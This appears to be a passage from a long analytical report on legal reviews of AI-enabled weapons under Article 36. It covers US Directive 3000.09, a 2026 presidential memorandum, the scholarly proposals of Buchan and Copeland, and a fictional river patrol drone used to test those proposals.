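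Israel has not joined the Protocol, and outsiders know less about its practice. The military's International Law Department advises on new weapons, and Israel has told other governments that it conducts legal reviews. It does not publish the reviews, or a procedure as detailed as Britain's or Australia's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Israeli lawyers reviewed Lavender or Gospel before the war in Gaza, or whether they thought software that recommends targets needed review.

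Lawyers in all four countries depend on a file that the project's own staff assemble. For a missile, the file holds drawings, accuracy figures and wound data, which the state or its contractor produced and can reproduce. For a commercial model, the contractor may know only what its developer chose to disclose. The procedures allow comparable evidence about a model, but their designers assumed that someone on the project would have it.

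### Three American processes

The United States publishes far more about its rules than any other country. "Weapons review" there can mean a legal review under the law of war, a policy review by senior officials, or test and evaluation, which *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes. The three processes use much of the same evidence, but a weapon can do well in one and badly in another. For example, a drone that hits everything it aims at may still be unlawful.

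| Process | Question | Who answers it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war review | Could forces lawfully use this weapon? | Lawyers of the service that is acquiring it | The rules, and a few old reviews |
| Senior policy review | Does this autonomous weapon meet the Pentagon's policy? | Three senior officials | The directive, but not decisions under it |
| Test and evaluation | What does the system do, and within what limits? | The service's testers, with a central office overseeing larger programmes | Summaries, mostly for larger programmes |

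**Law-of-war review.** The United States has required these reviews since 1974, and the requirement is now in Directive 5000.01, the Defense Department's basic rules for acquiring equipment. Lawyers in the army, navy and air force each review their own service's weapons. The department's Law of War Manual has them ask three of the questions on Lawand's list, about superfluous injury, inherently indiscriminate weapons and specific bans. If the weapon passes, the lawyers also consider whether the law restricts how forces may use that type of weapon.

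For the model in the river drone, the main question is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and the word "inherently" makes that hard to establish. A drone that is reliable on an empty river but dangerous beside a village is not inherently indiscriminate. An American lawyer who wanted to impose a condition on its use near villages would have to do so in the last step of the review, which covers restrictions.

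**Senior policy review.** The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds requirements for weapons with autonomous functions. The current public version (2023) replaced a 2012 directive and defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

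Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. Formal development usually begins once engineers have settled a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and the department's AI office supports these officials.

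At each stage the officials must verify seven things, one of which is that lawyers have completed a review. Before development a preliminary legal review is enough. The officials also verify

- that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the American standard for human control;
- that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator;
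- that its logic for selecting targets, together with the plan for using it, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- and that there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

Before a state fields a weapon, reviewers look for evidence that these measures have worked. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

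The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior approval. The most important is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Two others are weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision. One of these groups defends bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, and the other defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels. The last group is weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence may also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The services must still conduct the legal review, which is a separate duty.

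The river drone would need senior approval. It is semi-autonomous most of the time because an operator normally confirms each strike, but the directive applies to any weapon that also has an autonomous mode. No exemption covers an armed patrol that continues after the radio link fails, because the drone is not defending anything under attack and no operator is supervising it.

The officer's order to stop the bridging equipment does not keep the drone semi-autonomous once it loses its link. Under the directive's definitions, the officer must have chosen specific targets or a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any lorry within 500 metres of the river and moving towards the bank" is a general class of targets, which does not count. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder case. A brigade sends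 a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A language model that rewrites target descriptions in flight would constantly produce such cases.

What the senior review checks matters as much as whether it happens. The farmer's lorry was inside the area and time window the commander had set, so the check on time and area would not have prevented the strike. The check on risks to non-targets might have prevented it, but only if the officials treated the model's writing of target descriptions as part of the weapon's logic for selecting targets.

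If the army then removed the autonomous mode, the system would no longer need the senior review, although the same model would still write the same descriptions and the operator would see only the vehicles that matched them. The system would still need a legal review and testing. The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover most planning and targeting software or the network-defence tool that can break into an attacker's server.

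Two of the directive's general requirements are a poor fit for general-purpose models. One is an ethical principle that the department's AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A contractor could meet it by restricting what the model accepts and produces. The other is a design requirement that technologies and data sources be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by the relevant personnel, to a degree that fits the harm a mistake could do. Applied strictly, this requirement would be very hard to meet with any commercial model whose developer keeps its training data private, but the word "appropriate" in the directive lets officials ask for less.

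**Test and evaluation.** Tests have to establish how the system behaves, because lawyers and senior officials cannot do so from their desks. The directive requires hardware and software trials, realistic trials with troops using the system, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. It applies however the department buys the weapon, including through fast purchasing routes. After the first operational trials, testers must examine further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work.

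Experiments do not count as fielding, however, so a unit could try a new language model on its drones during an exercise before any official had approved the drones for operational use. This is how experiments should work, as long as somebody notices when an experiment has become the unit's normal way of operating.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It directs the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The department must then review the directive every year. The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions, approvers or exemptions. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also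 follow the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to its deployment, while requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The Pentagon had not published an updated Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. On 23 September, three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton discussed the directive's senior review in the present tense. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without releasing it. Withholding the text would be a change, because the department released the 2023 version to the public. It is not publicly known whether the new version will keep the two approvals, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American procedure.

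For a reviewer, the memorandum's rules on companies may matter as much as the update. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The condition about knowledge and approval could apply only to modification, in which case a company may never hold the power to switch a system off, or to the whole list, in which case the government could agree to such a power. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it the second way and connects the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons.

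The ban on secret modification should help reviewers. A lawyer who approves a configuration needs to know that it will stay the same, and commercial developers often update their models without giving customers much detail. With this clause in the contract, the army could insist on notice. But the clause requires only the government's knowledge and approval, and the official who approves an update may be a contracting officer who never tells the lawyer.

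Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate the contracts of any company that has repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which it is a subcontractor. They may do so for default or, without blaming the company, for convenience. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, for example for operational needs or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Ending a contract could force a change of model in a weapon that reviewers had already approved. An exception would give the army up to a year to replace the model and review the weapon again.

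Other deadlines will add to reviewers' work. The agencies had 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. In the same period, the National Security Agency's director, acting for the defence secretary, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI. If the methods are good, they could give weapons lawyers a common way to describe what a tester found, which they badly need. The memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". It does not mention legal reviews of weapons, so the requirement in Directive 5000.01 still stands.

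### A smaller test office and a new command

Directive 3000.09 gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a small Pentagon office independent of the people buying the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, approves the trial plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the results give enough confidence. If a software change after the first trials gives a weapon a new way of operating, further tests take place "as directed" by the office.

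In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. Its civilian posts were to fall from 82 to 30. He argued that some of its work was redundant and went beyond what the law required. The armed services conduct most of the trials themselves and will continue to do so. But the cut leaves fewer people who can tell a service that its trials were too easy, and weapons with changeable software need that kind of supervision more often than missiles do. Later trials that depend on the office's direction may not happen if nobody there has time to ask for them.

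Those who favour faster procurement have a real complaint about testing. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that weapons programmes have cited problems found during testing as a cause of delay. It proposes involving testers earlier, before designs are finished. This would suit a weapon built on a general-purpose model, because the contractor can change the model's instructions easily in the first months but much less easily once a whole planning system depends on them. It is hard to see how a test office with half its staff could take on this earlier work as well.

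The Pentagon is preparing to field many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating a unified combatant command requires legislation, but the planners wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act in time.

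The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and the Pentagon wants it to have powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to order legal reviews. Other combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons as approved, but need not have them reviewed. If the new command buys its own drones, the updated directive will have to add it to the first group, or no one will be clearly responsible for ordering reviews of the weapons that most need them.

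### What outsiders can see

Article 36 does not require a state to publish its determinations. The Protocol does require parties to tell one another about the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, which covers the review procedure but not the findings. States have reason to keep reviews secret because they record a weapon's weaknesses, such as the weather in which its sensor fails, and an enemy could use that information. A review is also legal advice, which governments seldom release, and it may contain a contractor's trade secrets.

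Legal reviews of simple weapons have occasionally been published. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a journal of the US Army's legal corps, published a review of a combat shotgun. The review covered the military need for the weapon, the behaviour of its pellets and the history of such weapons, including Germany's 1918 protest against American shotguns, and concluded that the shotgun was lawful. Any lawyer can check its reasoning against the rules and disagree with it.

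No government is known to have published a review of a weapon that contains a general-purpose AI model, or of such a model used as a means of warfare. States rarely publish reviews of ordinary weapons either, so some may have carried out such a review without disclosing it. But outsiders can't tell whether reviewers treat the model as part of the weapon, what test results they accept, or whether they have ever refused approval because they did not understand a model's behaviour.

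The Pentagon does not publish lists of the weapons that have passed or failed the senior review, or of any waivers. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the department has not directly said that it has fielded none. When the current directive appeared, Human Rights Watch (2023), together with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver. It also noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

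Legislation already requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, so members might learn of an update that the Pentagon never posted on its website. The Institute for Law & AI discusses provisions of a defence act, including the autonomous weapons waiver policy. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

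NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors, who surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included systems that identify battlefield targets or help with tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which are nonbinding guidance from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

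Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, some were at an early stage, and the survey was about responsible-AI guidance, not legal review. The answers about monitoring are still worrying. Directive 3000.09 makes a monitoring regime a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. Some of the ten projects may never come under that requirement, because they are not weapons or because a person selects the targets. For those, the legal reviewer may be the only official with the authority to insist on monitoring, if American policy requires a legal review at all.

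## The view that existing reviews are enough

The law of weapons mostly concerns effects, so a reviewer establishes what a weapon does to people and objects when forces use it as expected, and seldom needs to know how it works inside. On this view, a general-purpose model is one more component and raises no new legal question. If the engineers cannot show what the model will do, the reviewer restricts or refuses the weapon, and Article 36 already provides for both.

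Governments on both sides of the debate over an autonomous weapons treaty agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons. Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE (2025), the expert group that holds the UN talks on autonomous weapons, IHL governs every weapon "regardless of the technology used" and binds states and people, "not machines". The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) quotes an article on using AI to find and strike enemy artillery, according to which the new systems "do not change what the law demands".

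### Buchan's argument

Buchan develops the argument furthest. Article 36 calls for a legal determination, so in his view the reviewer does not have to judge whether a weapon is efficient, ethical or good value. The reviewer does not have to be an engineer either, but must understand the technology well enough to follow the training and test results, and may need help from the company that built it.

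AI makes weapons harder to review. Developers can't always explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and its training data may not resemble the places where forces will use it. Some systems keep learning after testing. An enemy may also tamper with the system or disguise a target, causing the system to mistake, for example, a school bus for a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure.

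If they fail, the reviewer can require the army to use the system only in defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control for as long as it is deployed. If those limits are technically impossible or prove inadequate, the reviewer may have to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

This depends heavily on whether a reviewer who is unsure about a weapon should approve or reject it, which Article 36 does not specify. The text supports Buchan's view that doubt should count against approval, because a state must "determine" whether the weapon's use would be prohibited, and a lawyer who cannot tell has not done so. But an American lawyer looking for proof that a weapon is inherently indiscriminate might find none and approve it. The same uncertainty about a model would then lead one country to approve a weapon and another to reject it.

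Buchan also differs from the simplest version of the view, in which only effects matter and a long run of good test results would be enough. He asks for a technical explanation too.

His second main claim is that a review should be a "dyadic", or two-way, process that keeps unlawful weapons out and shows commanders how to use the remaining ones lawfully. His clearest example is the unmanned vehicle with a machine gun, which can reliably distinguish combatants from civilians only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. Instead of calling the vehicle lawful or unlawful in general, the reviewer can give the commander a checklist of those conditions, and the commander deploys it only when they are met. Under Australia's guide to weapons reviews, such a weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

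The conditions can also address harms that an accurate system would cause. Where's Daddy?, the Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, could work perfectly and still expose families and neighbours to attack, and some of the people it tracks are low-ranking. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require them to estimate that harm carefully before each strike, and remind them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. For a mass surveillance system, the relevant law would include the right to privacy, and the reviewer might ask commanders to limit how widely and for how long they watch.

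Buchan says less about what commanders should tell reviewers. He cites a 2023 expert meeting whose participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which a weapon had been reviewed. An adviser who knew those conditions could tell when the weapon needed another review and when ordinary legal advice would be enough. But a commander might discover that dust confuses the gun-carrying vehicle, which nobody had tested in dust. Buchan does not describe how that discovery would reach the reviewer, and he rejects continuous review in favour of a new review after a material change.

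### Conditions for the river drone

Applied to the fictional patrol drone, the argument is stronger than it may sound in the abstract. Suppose its recogniser makes few mistakes about tanks and bridging vehicles in daylight, and many in fog. Nobody can explain why the general-purpose model writes the target descriptions it does. A reviewer following Buchan might approve the drone on these conditions:

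- When the radio link is down, the drone may attack only what the recogniser labels a tank or a bridging vehicle. An operator must confirm any attack on a lorry or a bus, whatever description the model has written.
- Before launch, an officer reads the description as a plain list of labels, places and times, and signs it. In flight the model may change the route but not the description.
- The army uses the drone only to defend the crossing. Software outside the model keeps it within a marked stretch of river, which the commander has checked for civilian traffic that day.
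- Attacks without confirmation are allowed only in daylight and clear weather, and only for 20 minutes after the link fails. The drone then flies home.
- The approval covers only the listed configuration.

The first condition would have saved the farmer, and the reviewer could have written it without understanding why the model produced the word "lorry". Ordinary software enforces the condition, so it also works when the officer is tired or the order is badly worded.

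With this restriction, a drone without a link can no longer stop the bridging equipment that the enemy was moving on civilian lorries, which is what the officer wanted it to do. It could still, without breaking any software limit, attack civilian engineers who bring up a bridging vehicle to replace a road bridge after a flood. Only the commander's check on the day would prevent this. But weapons law and targeting law have always divided the work this way, with the reviewer setting limits and the commander judging the circumstances.

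### What Russia and the United States argue

Some governments make a different claim, that the rules themselves need no additions. Buchan's argument concerns what a review can do under whatever rules bind the state, and he expects a new review if those rules change. Neither claim implies that national reviews are good, and Buchan thinks states should put more resources into them.

Russia, which is bound by Article 36, has taken the more categorical position. In October 2025, Vorontsov told a UN General Assembly committee that there were "no convincing grounds" for further restrictions on weapons that use AI (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). He pointed to the existing bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and to Article 36 reviews, and argued that such weapons can be more accurate than human operators. Russia accepts human control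 as an important limit, but wants each state to choose its form, including forms other than direct control.

The measures Russia regards as sufficient are quite close to the river drone's conditions. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists limits on types of target, area, time and scale of attack, along with realistic testing and a means of switching the weapon off. It contrasts these measures with Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Russian operators steer some short-range drones through a fibre-optic cable, which gives them real-time control even under jamming, and have used these drones to hunt civilians. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured.

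That record is strong evidence against Russia's claim that better technology brings better compliance. It is weaker evidence about whether the law is adequate, because deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime and a weapons review considers expected use, not every abuse. It does show that a condition offers little protection when the state that wrote it doesn't intend to obey the law.

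According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates regularly argue that IHL already requires human judgement in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions. They add that people remain accountable, including the lawyers who review a weapon before it is fielded. They also argue that fixed standards of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignored them. This last argument is a military reason to avoid new rules, and it would apply even if existing law had gaps.

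At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that by September a senior diplomat thought the American position had hardened over six months. The United States wanted something like guidelines because it held that IHL already provided a framework, and Russia, India and Turkey supported it. JURIST, a legal news site, reported that the United States and Russia kept to much the same views at the November conference.

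The United States also objects to UN control of AI on grounds of sovereignty, a position a government could hold even if it believed the law needed a good deal of work. In November 2025 it voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that it had supported a similar text a year earlier. The United States' *Explanation of vote* rejects any UN effort "to assert control over AI" as a violation of sovereignty and holds up the Pentagon's own policies as the "gold standard". Two weeks before the vote, however, a statement by the United States (2025) had called the expert group the best forum for work on autonomous weapons and encouraged more states to endorse a set of draft articles on them. The United States was evidently willing to discuss an international text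 in a body that works by consensus, where it has a veto.

The September session gave some reason to doubt the claim that existing law is enough. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that the two countries also had requirements for systems to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way deleted. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

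If IHL already requires predictability, as the ICRC's comparison with blind firing implies, deleting the words changed nothing for reviewers, and it is hard to see why two delegations would spend the last day of the talks removing them. If IHL doesn't require it, a reviewer who rejects a weapon for being unpredictable has a weaker legal case than Buchan supposes. The reviewer would have to show that unpredictability makes the weapon impossible to direct or to limit, which may be true for some combinations of model and weapon but not others.

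American reviewers can still rely on Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text contains several provisions like those removed in Geneva. But the directive is policy, not law, and the president has already ordered the Pentagon to update it.

### When the reviewer can't name the danger

The checklist for the gun-carrying vehicle works because testers can vary the conditions that make it dangerous. Three speeds, three kinds of ground and four kinds of weather give 36 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 3,600 trials. A commander can then quickly see which combination applies that day.

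With a general-purpose model, the wording of an order may be enough to make a weapon dangerous. The river drone went wrong because an officer mentioned civilian lorries while describing the enemy's equipment, and a reviewer would have had no particular reason to list that as a hazard alongside fog. A condition forbidding ambiguous orders wouldn't help, since the officer thought the order was clear. Reviewers can only write conditions for dangers that somebody has found, and it is disputed how many dangers of this kind testers could find beforehand.

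Supporters of existing reviews have a good answer, which is to limit the effects the model can have instead of what soldiers may type. The conditions on the river drone mostly do this, and they work because all the model's output for the drone ends up as labels, places and times, which ordinary software can check against a list.

A planning assistant that writes a three-page assessment for a brigade staff gives the reviewer nothing similar to check, and its use is much harder to describe. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), which calls legal reviews essential but insufficient, gives breadth as one reason the established method does not transfer easily to military AI. AI is a set of techniques that forces apply to targeting, command and intelligence alike. A reviewer can attach conditions to Where's Daddy? without testing it,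 because the risk is clear from its purpose. Very little can be learned from the purpose of a planning assistant, which can change with the next request.

The restriction Buchan leaves on such a tool is direct human control, which may not be enough when the output is fluent text. The American analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was in control at every step, and the error still went out as an intelligence report.

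The reviewer could refuse approval, and early in 2026 had unusually good evidence for refusing at least fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on such weapons, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Models have improved since then, so his judgement may be out of date, but under Buchan's burden of proof the developer would have to show that. The company kept its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A Pentagon lawyer who refused approval on the same ground would be opposing something the department had just fought a supplier to obtain. The law permits that refusal, but existing reviews are enough only if the lawyers are independent enough to make it.

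## The view that reviews must continue through a system's life

Supporters of lifelong review accept the duty in Article 36 and most of the traditional method, but object to reviewing a weapon only once, before fielding. They start from gaps such as the lack of any channel in Buchan's two-way process for a commander to tell the lawyer who approved a gun-carrying vehicle that dust confuses it. The practice of reviewing once developed for weapons that, like artillery shells, stay the same for decades and leave the choice of target to a person. The river drone differs on both counts, since its contractor can replace the model next month and the model describes what to attack.

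Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that an assessment made before fielding gives assurance afterwards only if the system does not change. Companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and keep updating and retraining it. Wood and Hamilton explain that armies want this because a fielded model benefits from retraining on data from the current theatre. They add that testing one version can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next. A lawyer who reviews the system only once may therefore be reviewing a version that the troops are about to replace.

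Even a weapon that never changes produces new evidence when it is used. Medicines regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a drug because trials miss the rare ones, and the same reasoning applies to weapons. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) worked with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to draw lessons from other fields of regulation. It recommended procedures that start ongoing reviews automatically and prompt a further review when new evidence of harm appears.

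Article 36 is an awkward basis for this view because its list of occasions for review ends with adoption. Goussac and Liivoja rely instead on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which isn't limited to new weapons or to the time before use. It is vague, which makes it a poor substitute for Article 36 before a weapon is fielded but useful afterwards, because a duty to ensure respect for the law has no end date. On their reading, though, the duty requires only reasonable steps, and a government could argue that ordinary legal advice to commanders was one.

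### Copeland's functional approach

Repeating the traditional review every few months would achieve little, because much of it concerns the warhead. Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, proposes an additional step in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). He argues that the legal risk of autonomy comes less from the weapon itself than from how forces use it, so a reviewer must check whether the software can carry out targeting tasks as the law requires. The step can come before the traditional ones or, when an army adds AI to an existing weapon, after them. In outline, the reviewer

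1. identifies each targeting function that the machine performs and the rule of IHL that governs it;
2. sets the standard of compliance that the function must meet;
3. describes the circumstances in which the machine will perform it, and obtains performance data for them;
4. has the function tested in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, the weather and the tactical situation;
5. analyses the remaining legal risk, including any problem of reliability, predictability or explainability, and settles how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it.

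The second step is the hardest. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify an acceptable error rate. Copeland asks for standards without specifying how to express them, but engineers can only test against a number or a yes-or-no question, so the reviewer has to choose one and defend it. A reasonable starting point is the performance of trained officers on the same task.

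The river drone's model writes target descriptions that turn the commander's order into instructions about what to attack, work a staff officer would previously have done. Distinction and the duty to verify targets govern this task. The standard might be that a description covers a vehicle only if an officer with the same information could lawfully attack it.

To test this, the army could write 400 varied orders and ask a panel of officers and lawyers to mark which vehicles each order allows the drone to attack. Suppose 12 of the model's 400 descriptions (3 per cent) cover a vehicle that the panel ruled out, compared with 4 (1 per cent) when staff officers do the task. If 9 of the model's 12 errors involve an enemy who is using civilian vehicles, the reviewer has found the problem before it affects a farmer, and can require an operator to confirm any attack on a lorry.

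This partly solves the problem that nobody would think to list an officer's mention of civilian lorries as a hazard. A reviewer who starts from the camera will think of fog, but one who starts from distinction will ask when military and civilian objects resemble each other, and an obvious answer is when the enemy drives civilian lorries. The 400 orders still cover very little of what officers might type, and how well such tests predict behaviour is a separate question.

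Replanning in flight leads to a different result. The relevant rule is the duty to take precautions, and the commander has already taken one by checking a stretch of river for civilian traffic at certain hours. If jamming forces a new route, the model might send the drone over a ferry landing just as the ferry arrives. The reviewer can set a yes-or-no standard that no plan may enter a place at an hour the commander has not cleared. Ordinary software can check every plan against that standard and send the drone home if none passes. The reviewer then mainly has to test the checking software, which is far easier than testing the model. A reviewer who approved or refused "the AI" as a whole would have missed this difference.

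Copeland would spread the review over three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, they decide before fielding whether the weapon is lawful, and in the governance stage they monitor it in use. For the drone, lawyers would tell the contractor before fine-tuning that the model's descriptions must be plain lists an officer can read. After fielding, the unit would keep every description the model wrote, and a lawyer would read a sample of them along with reports of problems such as dust. Australia wrote the functional step into its revised guide and planned in 2024 to try it for one to two years.

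Buchan's alternative, a new review only after a material change, is similar to continuing review in that somebody has to monitor the weapon to know when such a change has happened. States have also accepted part of the functional approach. The UN expert group agreed by consensus in 2023 that reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of target, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. The agreement includes the words "as appropriate", so each state can decide how seriously to take these factors.

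### What the Good Practices recommend

Copeland, Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf have turned this thinking into the *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) released a draft on autonomous weapons in August 2024. The project ran alongside a series of expert meetings. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting in Sydney attended by experts from eight states. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the next meeting, in Geneva, where governments presented their own procedures.

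In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja advise states not to be legalistic about whether a review is due. Lawyers could argue for months over whether a planning assistant is a means or a method of warfare. It is quicker to ask whether the assistant does anything that international law regulates, such as ranking targets.

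They also treat the review as one piece of advice among several. A finding that the expected use is unlawful should override all other advice, but a favourable finding should not oblige anyone to buy the system. This matters for general-purpose models because a lawyer may find a planning tool lawful under certain conditions while engineers think it too erratic to be worth having.

Two further recommendations are organisational. States that speed up procurement should decide in advance where the legal reviews fit, because development no longer runs in a straight line from design to delivery. They should also plan how to get performance data from companies, since contracts and trade secrets often restrict access to it. All of this advice is sensible, and a ministry could adopt most of it without new law. But it does not specify how good a model's results must be, so two ministries could follow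 it and reach opposite conclusions about the drone.

### Advisers inside defence firms

Wood and Hamilton want review to start even earlier and run alongside development. They propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice at the firms' discretion. They intend the arrangement to serve all three American processes, and think it can speed up reviews "without adding oversight or overhead".

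Supporters of continuing review oppose cutting it to keep pace with wars like the one in Ukraine. They argue that many rules that look pointless came from past accidents, some of them fatal, and that cutting paperwork doesn't remove the slow part, which is finding out what a machine-learning system does. A late review also leaves the officials who buy weapons far behind the technology, and any defect it finds forces the firm to rework every version built on the defective one.

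The last point is the most persuasive because it appeals to the contractor's own interest. If a lawyer learns in the second month that the drone's model may output any of the recogniser's dozen labels, the contractor can restrict the list in an afternoon. If the lawyer learns this after two years, when the planning software and the operators' training are both based on the full list, the same change could delay the weapon by months.

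### What cyber weapons have taught reviewers

Military lawyers already review software that keeps changing. Operators usually tailor a cyber weapon to one operation or target and may have to modify it often, even during hostilities. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Nicolò Borgesano, formerly of the centre, draw lessons for AI from reviews of cyber weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

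Their most useful example is Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of operations and combines the review with the duty to take precautions, so the reviewer knows the actual target. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army lawyers, want to move reviews closer to the front for autonomous weapons too. In the Lieber Institute article with the tyre-covered tanks, they call the Army's central legal office a "single point of failure". Under one of their proposals, headquarters would review the base system and lawyers in the theatre would review changes to it. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) records that the ICRC convened lawyers, soldiers and engineers in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss weapons that many separate groups develop and modify.

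Delegation would suit some changes to the river drone. If engineers retrain the recogniser on a new type of bridging vehicle, a theatre lawyer can compare the old and new error counts. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers in the field will have the technical knowledge to review AI, or be able to reach people who do, and that doubt seems right when the change is a new version of the language model.

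Cyber tools also differ from AI models in how a reviewer learns what has changed. A programmer who modifies a cyber tool can usually show the lawyer the altered lines. Retraining a model produces no such list, and Wood and Hamilton warn that a small change to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. An army can therefore review models as often as it reviews cyber tools, but it has to repeat all of a model's tests each time, including those for functions nobody meant to change.

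### Money, people and the model's maker

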